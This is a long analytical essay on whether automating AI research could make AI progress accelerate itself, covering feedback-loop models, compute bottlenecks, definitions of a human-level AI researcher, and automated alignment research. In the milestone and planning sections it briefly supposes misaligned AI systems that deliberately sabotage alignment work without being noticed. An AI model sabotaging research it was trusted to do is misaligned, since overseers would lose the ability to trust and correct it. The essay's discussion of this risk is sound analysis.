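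Tadepalli works out how fast this has to happen. Suppose that each 1% rise in $A$ shrinks the human-only share of tasks by $\mu$%, and raises the amount of research that AI does with each unit of compute by $\eta$%. Self-sustaining acceleration then requires both

$$\lambda\eta>\beta\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\lambda\mu}{1-\sigma}>\beta$$

The first inequality requires AI labour to grow quickly enough, and the second requires the ceiling to rise quickly enough. Fast growth in one can't make up for slow growth in the other. If an AI system learned to do every research task but never became more efficient to run, the same computers would have to cover more and more tasks.

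Tadepalli estimates $\mu$ from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes half of the time. If a system can do every task shorter than its horizon, and research tasks have the same distribution of lengths as those in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The ceiling on research would then rise about 3.5 times as fast as necessary. AI labour would grow only 1.07 times as fast as necessary, too close to 1 to say whether it is enough.

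Tadepalli drew random values for the uncertain inputs 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that the 49% figure isn't the probability of an acceleration. In 80% of the draws, the efficiency of AI labour was the tighter constraint.

That last result depends heavily on treating a task's length as its difficulty. A researcher might need only five minutes to decide that a project isn't worth continuing, but an AI system that can code for a day may still make that decision badly. METR tests AI systems on software and research tasks with answers it can score, so its results probably understate how long people will keep making such decisions. Tadepalli also leaves out experimental compute, and a shortage of it could stop an acceleration even if both conditions hold.

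Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, similarly find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. They model many research fields, where progress in one aids progress in others, and an economy that funds more research as it grows.

To see why the links between fields matter, suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of software progress by 0.8% and the rate of chip progress by 0.3%, and that a 1% improvement in chips raises the rate of chip progress by 0.8% and the rate of software progress by 0.3%. Neither field would accelerate alone, because acceleration requires a 1% improvement to raise the rate of progress by more than 1%. But when both fields improve by 1%, each progresses 1.1% faster, so both accelerate.

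In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. This is evidence that modest automation elsewhere can matter a lot, but the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which is much of what is in dispute. Forethought's earlier, non-mathematical *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* guessed that software feedback had about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration by itself. It put the chance at about 65% for better chip technology and about 80% for greater chip production.

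### The core feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues avoid having to know exactly how people, AI and compute combine. They ask how much further improvement follows from a small improvement in AI. In what they call the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. With constant exponents, their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

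$$\underbrace{\frac{\lambda}{\beta}}_{\text{return to research}}\times\underbrace{\varepsilon_{R,C}}_{\substack{\text{research effort gained}\\\text{from capability}}}\times\underbrace{\varepsilon_{C,A}}_{\substack{\text{capability gained}\\\text{from efficiency}}}>1$$

The symbol ε stands for an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Cunningham and colleagues base their measure of capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, in points. They treat the exponential of that score as capability, so a given percentage change in capability always corresponds to the same change in points.

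They estimate the return to research from history. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about $\ln 3/\ln 3=1$. They take the third term from the relationship between training compute and the index, which gives about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index ($6.5\times\ln 2$).

With these values, the middle term has to exceed $1/6.5\approx0.15$, which means each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so in this model Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer version made its research 15% more productive.

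To see how close Anthropic is, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, which scored 16 points lower. They assume the older model provided no uplift and use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff later reported. This gives $(\ln 4)/16\approx0.087$, so uplift grew by about 9% per point.

The arithmetic is right, although 0.15 is a logarithmic rate. In ordinary compound growth, the threshold is closer to 17% per point, while the estimate is still 9%. To meet the threshold over 16 points, the uplift would need to be about 12-fold. Anthropic's staff reported about that much uplift in the informal polls of October 2026, but with a newer internal model.

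Multiplying the three terms gives about 0.56, so a 1% improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another 0.56% through the loop. That is too little for self-sustaining acceleration. But if people and compute keep growing at a steady rate and the loop stays at this strength, algorithmic progress will settle at about $1/(1-0.56)\approx2.3$ times the rate it would have had without the loop.

AI progress can also accelerate through economic loops, in which better AI earns companies more money and they buy more compute. Cunningham and colleagues show that the contributions of these loops add to that of the core loop, though they expect economic loops to be slower. With the core loop at 0.56, economic loops contributing another 0.44 would be enough for AI progress to speed itself up. There is little direct evidence on how strong the economic loops are.

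### How much the calibration can bear

The fourfold figure is the weakest input. Staff estimated their own productivity. They also had access to Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the difference between two other models. If the true uplift was 2.5-fold, as Kwa estimated for coding tools, the result is about 6% per point. Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would overstate the gain in total research effort, which also depends on compute for experiments.

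An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If AI had provided no uplift over the first eight points and fourfold uplift over the last eight, each of those last eight would have raised productivity by 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably growing. The calculation is therefore better evidence about Anthropic's average over the period than about its position at the end.

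A different return to research could also change the result. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth that covers every stage of making a model. If efficiency grew tenfold while research inputs still tripled, the return would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. However, tenfold growth doesn't fit well with the figure of 6.5, because it would add 15 index points a year through algorithms alone, and Claude took more than a year to gain 16 points from better algorithms and more compute together.

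Other evidence suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing more than threefold a year while algorithms still improve threefold a year, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is above 15%.

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's nine authors, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Because its inputs are so uncertain, the calibration is more useful for showing what to measure than for deciding whether an acceleration has begun. A company that knew how much each new model increased its total research output could replace the calibration's weakest number with that figure.

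### Growth spurts

Even a loop that is strong enough today may not stay that way. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to produce "growth spurts", in which it rapidly improves some algorithms until the rest hold back overall progress.

Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses 50 units of compute, and that AI is good at improving only the second. Making the second process 10% more efficient at first lowers total compute by 4.5%. After AI has made that process ten times as efficient, the total is 55 units, and another 10% gain lowers it by less than 1%. Training can never become more than twice as efficient overall, because the first process still uses 50 units. This is Amdahl's law applied to compute instead of working time.

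As the improvements contribute less to overall efficiency, they also do less to make the next AI system better, so the loop weakens. The spurt ends unless AI learns to improve the first process too. Some algorithms may also have little room left for improvement, which would end a spurt sooner.

Agents working alone already show a similar pattern on a small scale. When METR had them speed up the training code from the nanoGPT competition, they found cheap improvements early, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors estimated that their labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, and returns to spending on human labour diminished far more slowly. This was only one narrow optimisation problem, so agents might have more room to improve newer or less polished code.

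A growth spurt could look much like the start of a sustained acceleration. Tracking which parts of AI development are improving could help tell them apart. If nearly all the gains come from making existing models cheaper to run, while new architectures arrive no faster than before, the acceleration will probably be short.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI could also get much better at AI research without improving as quickly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output in the rest of the economy. The core loop needs only narrow capabilities.

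Suppose algorithmic efficiency starts to grow twice as fast, but each improvement adds half as much to broad capabilities as before. AI research would speed up, while AI's usefulness elsewhere would keep growing at the same pace. This might happen if companies had plenty of data and automatic tests for optimising algorithms, but too little data on how to manage a hospital or negotiate a contract.

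Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They suggest it could also extend to mathematics, software and parts of chemistry, where automatic tests work well. But the acceleration might not stay narrow. An AI system that was good only at optimising benchmarks could still discover a way for models to learn from much less data, which would help with almost everything.

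The distinction also weakens the calibration, because the Epoch Capabilities Index measures performance on a wide range of tests, while the loop depends on research ability. If Claude has improved faster at AI research than at the tasks in the index, one index point may correspond to a large gain in research ability. The per-point figures would then be hard to extrapolate to models with a different mix of strengths.

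### Labour and experimental compute

Compute could limit an acceleration even if AI took over every task from people. The relevant σ here measures how easily research labour, human or AI, can substitute for experimental compute. Choosing experiments better saves compute, but a company may eventually have to test its ideas in large experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyse what happens once AI can fully replace human researchers, with compute fixed. When σ is above 1, progress accelerates if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$. When σ is below 1, compute caps research effort, and progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

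If σ is exactly 1, the condition is that $\lambda$ multiplied by labour's share of research effort exceeds $\beta$. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's share of research effort were also a third, $\lambda/\beta$ would have to be above 3, which is higher than any of the estimates from chess, vision or language models.

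To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. When they measured compute directly, their estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments the companies could run at the scale of their largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution.

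The conflict arises because compute got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Suppose that, with wages constant, the price of compute falls by 90% and a company buys 30 times as much of it per researcher. That implies a σ of about 1.5. But if the company's largest models now need 100 times as much compute, an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much as before, and the company can run only 30% as many per researcher. That implies a σ of about 0.5. The same purchases can therefore make compute look like a substitute for researchers or a complement to them, depending on whether experiments have to be run at the scale of the largest models.

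The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that how many experiments of the largest size a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

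The estimate of 2.58 isn't very stable either. With a different method for calculating the price of compute, it falls to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar across all such checks, but a value below 1 would put a ceiling on research. (The standard error is about 0.1, so it could also be slightly above 1.)

That ceiling depends heavily on how far σ is below 1. Suppose labour and compute each account for half of research effort, and the supply of AI labour becomes unlimited while compute stays fixed. Research effort can then only double if σ is 0.5, but it can rise roughly 300-fold if σ is 0.89. Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, says that how long an acceleration could last depends on the strength of this complementarity, for which it knows of no good estimate.

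Some evidence suggests that large experiments matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found algorithmic efficiency improving about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If many improvements help only in large models, a company can't discover or confirm them all with small experiments. But researchers may have found so many such improvements because they expected compute to keep growing. An AI system that had to improve itself with a fixed amount of compute might look for algorithms that work well at small scale.

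AI could also relax the bottleneck by getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If a company can learn as much from an experiment at a thousandth of full scale, the compute for one full-scale experiment is enough for a thousand small ones. Whitfill and Wu hold this ability constant. If it improved along with AI, the second estimate would no longer imply a fixed ceiling, because the effective number of experiments would keep growing.

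### Looking for acceleration in the pace of progress

Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI. A core loop with a strength of 0.56 would eventually more than double the pace, so the finding suggests either that the loop is weaker or that it reached this strength only recently. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, which is close to a doubling, but the estimate doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of additional compute.

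The pace of AI progress is an unreliable guide to whether that progress will sustain itself. Burtsev (2026) argues this in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, using a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number measures how much further improvement each improvement produces, after allowing for research getting harder. More staff and compute can make progress very fast while the number remains below 1, the threshold for self-sustaining progress. The number can also pass 1 without any visible change, because an improvement doesn't affect research until a new model has been developed with it.

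If the number is 1.05 and a new model takes six months to develop, the gains from an improvement grow by at most 5% every six months, which would be very hard to notice in benchmark scores. At 1.5, they could grow by up to 50% in the same time. Adding researchers or compute can't raise that limit unless it also shortens the development cycle or strengthens the feedback.

Burtsev also shows that AI companies can accelerate together even when none of them would alone, just as software and chips did in the earlier example. Improvements spread between companies through published methods, shared software and people changing jobs. Anthropic could therefore correctly find that its own feedback was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration and still be part of an industry whose progress was speeding itself up.

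## Whether a human-level AI researcher is a well-defined stage

Forecasts of AI progress usually refer to a human-level researcher rather than to the strength of a feedback loop. A human-level researcher is an AI system that could replace a skilled human researcher across the whole job. Companies and forecasters use several milestones roughly like this, but they don't all describe the same event.

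### The milestones in use

In *Alignment MVP* (2022), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed building a "minimal viable product" for alignment, a sufficiently aligned AI system that speeds up research on aligning more capable ones. It wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more ideas in parallel, and people often find it easier to recognise a good idea than to come up with one. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the same name for a stricter milestone.

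OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and that it aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, set deadlines for both in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has separate milestones for coding and for research as a whole, and Cunningham and colleagues define a milestone by cost.

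| Milestone | What counts as success | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment MVP (original) | Speeds up alignment research and is sufficiently aligned | Research without the system |
| Alignment MVP (strict) | Safely does every cognitive task in alignment research | Top human experts |
| Research intern | Does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a few days | A skilled researcher's time |
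| Automated AI researcher | Advances deep learning and alignment under human supervision | None given |
| Automated coder | Could replace a company's whole coding staff | The same staff working without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Makes all human researchers unnecessary | A staff as skilled as its top researcher |
| R&D automatability | Makes improvements on its own that are at least as good as researchers' | Researchers at the same cost |

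Under Leike's definition, a system could be useless at half the tasks in alignment research and still qualify, as long as it sped up the others enough to matter, while Carlsmith's definition requires it to match top experts at every task. An AI system that could do excellent research but deliberately sabotaged it would meet neither definition.

Carlsmith also distinguishes his milestone from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in making the research safe or good. People could still check the work of an AI system that was better than them at every part of the research, perhaps stepping in only when they found a problem.

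The definition of an automated coder has changed. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* used an earlier milestone, the superhuman coder, which had to do coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer but didn't have to choose or prioritise experiments. In December 2025, AI Futures Project required only that an automated coder, using 5% of the company's compute, get as much done as human coders would without AI. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

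No company actually faces that choice. One reader told AI Futures Project that losing the engineers could be anything from a catastrophe to something the company had already done because the engineers were no longer worth their pay. The reader found it unclear which point in this range marked the milestone. The project acknowledged the weakness but had found every alternative worse.

Another reader suggested using the point when spending on AI reaches some fraction of payroll. This would be easier to measure, but it could come at a very different time from the arrival of a human-level AI researcher. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million, probably more than most of these researchers earn, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably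 lower than its public prices. But people at OpenAI still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

Forecasters disagree about what an automated coder would have to do. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person a year. His colleague Eli Lifland put the task length at 125 years. They differed over how reliable the AI has to be and how to measure the length of tasks that many people work on in parallel.

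### The argument from separate tasks

In 2023, Leike was co-leading a team at OpenAI that planned to build a "human-level automated alignment researcher". Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, asked him what this meant. Leike said AI would be far better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, so the team would have to work out which tasks to hand over and in what order. He agreed with Filan that AI would take over one type of task from everyone on the team and then another, instead of replacing one employee after another.

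This way of thinking leads to an argument against treating human-level research as a single stage:

1. AI's ability relative to people varies from task to task.
2. As AI takes over some tasks, people spend more of their time on the others.
3. AI therefore matches people at different tasks at different times.
4. Most of the effect on research comes before AI matches people at the last task.

If all of this is right, there will be no point when AI is equal to a human researcher at every task, and the most important changes will come before AI has fully caught up.

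There is good evidence that ability varies by task. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, for example, were good at engineering but gave up on promising hypotheses too quickly. There is also some evidence that people move to other work. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents became good at troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them so that it could improve its systems in other ways. It's much less certain that most of the effect comes early, because that depends on how the tasks combine.

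### A researcher's week

Imagine a researcher whose week consists of five tasks that take a day each. An AI system can do all of them equally well, but at very different speeds:

| Task | AI's speed relative to the researcher | Days the AI needs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 100 | 0.01 |
| Summarising results | 20 | 0.05 |
| Fixing failed runs | 5 | 0.2 |
| Designing experiments | 1 | 1 |
| Choosing what to study | 0.1 | 10 |

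If the tasks can't substitute for each other, the AI alone takes 11.26 days to do a week's research, so it produces only 0.44 times as much as the researcher. But suppose the researcher only chooses what to study, and two copies of the AI do the other four tasks without taking up any of the researcher's time. Those tasks take 1.26 days of AI work, so two copies can keep up with the researcher. The researcher and the two copies together complete a week's research every day, which is five times as much as the researcher produced before.

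Now suppose the AI gets faster at choosing what to study and nothing else changes. It matches the unaided researcher's total output when it does this task at about 27% of the researcher's speed. When it is as fast as the researcher at this task, it can do the whole week's work in 2.26 days. It then produces 2.2 times as much as the researcher, so the two are never equal at everything.

The same AI would reach the milestones at different times. If this were alignment research and the AI were sufficiently aligned, it would meet Leike's definition from the start. It would pass the test for an automated coder, applied to the whole week's work, at 27%. Carlsmith's definition would arguably require full human speed at the last task, and by then the AI would be 100 times as fast at writing code.

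Under the definition by cost, whether research is automatable depends on the price of AI. If a day of AI work costs a fifth of a researcher's daily pay, the AI in the table can already do a week's research for 2.25 days' pay instead of 5, so research counts as automatable. But the laboratory could get the same research for about 1.25 days' pay by keeping the researcher to choose what to study. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies might still employ people in automatable research because of regulation or slow adoption, and companies might also do so because of comparative advantage.

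### Removing the last human task

In the example, output can't exceed five times its original level while people still do the last of the five tasks, however fast AI does the other four. A laboratory with 100 human researchers can therefore produce at most as much as 500 could without AI.

If AI learns to choose what to study as well and as fast as a person, the laboratory can run 900 copies of it on that task alongside its 100 researchers. The laboratory then produces the same output as 5,000 unaided researchers, provided it has enough compute for the other tasks and the experiments. Its output now depends on how much compute it can buy rather than how many people it can hire. This is a real threshold, and the task-based argument is wrong if it implies that nothing special happens when the last task is automated.

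It also weakens the claim that most of the effect comes before the last task. Leike told Filan that his team would want to automate 99% or 99.9% of tasks to get very large gains in research output. With no substitution between tasks, AI that did 90% of the original work instantly would raise output tenfold. At 99% the gain would be a hundredfold, and at 99.9% a thousandfold. The step from 99% to 99.9% therefore multiplies output tenfold, as much as the first 90% did. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts a level of automation at which the remaining human work could still matter a great deal by this calculation.

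A more defensible version of the argument is that large effects come before the last task is automated. The forecasts for coding support this. In August 2026, AI Futures Project expected that AI would have made coding about 20 times as fast by the time it could replace a company's coders (32 times in the project's full model).

The change at the end doesn't have to be abrupt, either. While the AI still takes ten times as long as a person to choose what to study, 1,000 copies can do as much of this task as 100 people, which doubles the laboratory's output. This may be expensive, but the number of researchers no longer strictly limits output. An abrupt change requires a task that AI goes from being unable to do at all to doing well. Some decisions about research may be like this, because running more copies of an AI with poor judgement doesn't produce good judgement.

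AI Futures Project calls the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher "natural stages" because new dynamics emerge at each point. After coding is automated, for example, further improvements in coding matter less and less because compute for experiments limits progress. But the project uses the same equations before and after each milestone, so one can also see the stages as gradual changes in what limits research.

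Full automation also does not guarantee runaway progress, because ideas may get harder to find too quickly. In the project's December 2025 simulations, better research taste alone was enough to make each doubling of uplift faster than the last in only 38% of cases.

### Learning the remaining tasks together

A person who joins a laboratory learns many parts of the job at once. A sufficiently general AI system might do the same, in which case it could reach human level on the remaining tasks at around the same time.

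The idea that a human-level AI researcher is a well-defined stage is most plausible if AI fails at the remaining tasks for the same reason. An agent might choose poor projects, misread surprising results and lose track of long experiments because it can't learn from months of experience. A new method that let it learn from that experience could then fix all three problems. If each problem has a different cause, fixing one won't help much with the others.

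Kokotajlo considers continual learning and learning from little data the two most plausible limitations of current AI. He isn't sure that AI needs human-level ability at either to automate research, because companies could regularly retrain their models on the experience of all their deployed agents. He also expects AI's research taste to have started improving significantly by the time AI makes coding 10 or 100 times as fast. In his version of the model, AI has the taste of a median researcher at an AI company when it makes coding about ten times as fast. That result depends on his assumptions about how taste improves, so it isn't independent evidence that coding ability and research taste will arrive together.

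AI Futures Project also mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste. If this result holds up, it is strong evidence against the view that taste will take much longer to automate than coding. But the test used tasks with verifiable answers, and the choices that most need taste often can't be verified for years.

Companies can also work on the gaps deliberately. *Four views of AI automation* (2025) argues that the best unit for studying automation is the whole AI laboratory, partly because a laboratory knows its bottlenecks and can record what its researchers do and train models to do the same. Such training should help most with tasks researchers do often, and least with rare ones such as choosing a research programme.

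One parameter in AI Futures Project's model of coding automation determines whether the hardest tasks form a long tail, so that AI still can't do some of them long after it can do most tasks, or whether AI learns to do them more "all at once". The project assumes that AI will eventually do every coding task, because it considers permanent exceptions unrealistic. That assumption may be right, but it doesn't determine how long the tail is.

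For many purposes, the length of the gap matters more than whether one exists. The AI in the example has to become ten times as fast at choosing what to study. This takes about 13 months if its speed doubles every four months, but more than six and a half years if it doubles every two years. A forecast covering several decades could reasonably treat a 13-month gap as a single point, but a company deciding what its researchers should work on next would need to know what happens during those months.

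The gap could be short even if AI has large effects before the milestone. A reader of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked whether AI could speed up development 10 or 100 times before a company could do without its engineers. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, and that the gain (the speedup factor minus one) was doubling every five months. If this continues, AI will make coding ten times as fast after about 16 months. It will make coding 20 times as fast, the speedup he estimates for the automated coder, after about 21 months. A tenfold speedup would then come before the automated coder, but only by about five months.

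### Planning with an inexact milestone

A milestone can be useful without being exact. Anthropic, for example, refers to a point after which its alignment work gets much easier if its models are well aligned, but misaligned models might sabotage the work without anyone noticing. Anthropic would therefore like to understand alignment thoroughly before that point. Its researchers can order their work around this goal even if nobody knows exactly when the point will arrive.

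Carlsmith's case for aiming at an alignment MVP doesn't depend on a precise date either. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the superintelligence by themselves, they could build the MVP first and use it to help with the rest.

Forecast dates can also depend less on a definition than its vagueness suggests. Replacing Kokotajlo's requirement of one-year tasks with Lifland's requirement of 125-year tasks delayed the forecast for an automated coder by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029, because the model's time horizon doubles about seven times in that period. The delay is this short only if time horizons grow that fast. METR found that changing a single parameter, which controls whether successive doublings get easier, could move the automated coder forecast from 2028 to 2049. AI Futures Project has since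 made coding uplift its preferred basis for the forecast.

### What OpenAI's intern can do

OpenAI's announcement allows a partial test of these arguments. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

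This doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern, because OpenAI's definition includes human direction. But the definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much direction it can receive, so two people with the same records could reasonably disagree about whether OpenAI reached the milestone in September or several months earlier.

Longer projects could need help much more often. If half of six-hour tasks finish without an intervention, and a three-day project is like four of them in a row, only about 6% of such projects would finish without one. The true figure could be higher if some projects are much easier than others. Either way, such a system would fall far short of the autonomous research that the cost-based definition requires.

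However, agents that need frequent intervention can still make researchers much more productive. Suppose an agent does tasks that would each take a researcher six hours. The researcher spends 30 minutes per task instructing the agent and checking its work, and has to intervene in 55% of tasks. If each intervention takes 15 minutes, the researcher spends an average of 38 minutes per task, about a ninth of the original time. If each takes three hours, the average is 129 minutes, more than a third of the original time. OpenAI's figure would be the same in both cases. It also excludes failed tasks, which can also waste a researcher's time.

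By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. As eWeek notes, this figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Similarly, the AI in the five-task example could run for days and still produce less than half of what one researcher does in a week.

OpenAI's data fit the task-based view in that high-level planning is still a minimal share of what its agents write. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because planning takes few words even when AI does all of it.

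Some evidence also supports the idea of a general learner. Between January and July, the agents' success rates generally rose for both shorter and longer tasks, and by August researchers were using agents more in every category of research work that OpenAI tracked. An AI that was learning the whole job at once would be expected to progress this broadly, but a collection of separate improvements could look the same.

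OpenAI measured human interventions by the length of the task, but measuring them by the kind of task would be more informative for this question. If interventions declined at a similar rate in coding, debugging and choosing experiments, "human-level researcher" might be a good approximation. If they became rare in coding but stayed common in choosing experiments, AI could make the company far more productive at most of its work and still be years from replacing a single researcher.

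## Which alignment research tasks AI can do

Suppose a team wants to stop a model from telling users what they want to hear, a failure known as sycophancy. The team has to decide what counts as sycophancy, think of a training method that might reduce it, build a test, run the experiment and interpret the results. Someone also has to work out how the problem might change in more capable models, and eventually judge whether a particular model is safe to release. Some of these outputs are much easier to check than others:

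| Task | A correct output | How people can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying what counts as failure | A definition that covers the harmful behaviour and leaves out the harmless | By arguing about difficult cases, with no independent standard |
| Proposing methods | A method that reduces the failure without damaging the model | By training a model with it and testing the model |
| Building tests | A test whose score matches how the model behaves elsewhere | Partly, by trying it on models with known faults |
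| Running experiments | Results that come from the stated procedure, without bugs or leaks | By reading the code and repeating the run |
| Interpreting results | A conclusion that goes as far as the evidence does | By making new predictions and testing them |
| Conceptual argument | A sound argument, for example about how future systems might fail | Mostly by thinking and debating |
| Judging whether a system is safe | An accurate estimate of the risk | Not by deploying it, since a mistake could be catastrophic |

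Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call a task "crisp" if success is verifiable and experts agree on the answer, and "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, like deciding whether a photo contains a bus. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until later experiments and Einstein's theory changed their minds. Physicists could correct that mistake because they could keep testing, but a company that wrongly judges a dangerous AI system to be safe may not get another try.

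### Carlsmith's division

Carlsmith groups research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they also judge whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data, but experiments and mathematics help settle disagreements. In "conceptual research", they can't use experiments or mathematics this way and must rely on reasoning about the claims. Relativity was a conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check it through mathematics and predictions.

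Alignment research includes improving measurable scores, studying surprising behaviour, and conceptual work. For example, a company can train a model to score better on an honesty test. Researchers studying surprising behaviour found that models trained on insecure code became misaligned in other ways. Early proposals for supervising AI through debate were conceptual because nobody could test them yet, but some of that work has become testable as models have improved.

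Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that experiments or formal proofs can check, most of which is experimental. Researchers can run experiments on AI models much faster than on animals or people, and they have full access to the models' internals. He is more worried about conceptual research, since people have a poor record of resolving disagreements about philosophy or forecasts of the distant future.

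But he argues that automating the first kind of work would help to automate the second:

1. Because people can check experimental alignment research, they can automate it at the level of top experts.
2. They could then run huge numbers of experiments on ways to evaluate work that is hard to check.
3. With better evaluation methods, they could automate conceptual research as well.

One such experiment would keep recent string theory results out of an AI system's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reproduce those results with the system's help, using different methods to check its claims. In another, researchers would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find them. They could also train a model on easy problems and test it on moderately hard ones, as evidence about how it will do on problems too hard for anyone to check.

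People might be able to build an AI system that does good conceptual research without doing much of that research themselves, so the argument isn't circular. Carlsmith compares this to building an AI system that can do physics, which doesn't require its developers to make new discoveries in physics.

### Nine agents and a single score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic that tests the first step of this argument. The researchers gave AI agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to train a stronger one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than they are.

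In the main version, each model saw two chat responses and had to predict which one people preferred. The weak teacher, a model with half a billion parameters, labelled the training examples, and some of its labels were wrong. The strong student had four billion parameters and had to learn as much as possible from these imperfect labels. The agents' score was the share of the performance gap they recovered:

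$$\text{PGR}=\frac{P_{\text{method}}-P_{\text{teacher}}}{P_{\text{correct labels}}-P_{\text{teacher}}}$$

Here $P_{\text{method}}$ is how well the student performs with the method being tested, and $P_{\text{correct labels}}$ is how well it performs when trained on correct labels. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time, a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, and a method gets the student to 75%, the method has recovered 75% of the 20-point gap.

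Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or about 800 hours combined, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings in a forum. They recovered 97% of the gap for about $18,000 in compute and model usage.

If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. But at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, their work would have cost $16,800, which is similar to the cost of the agents. More importantly, the researchers tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show what two people could have achieved with the same freedom.

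The 97% may also be too high, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts to the scoring server. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set more like a practice set.

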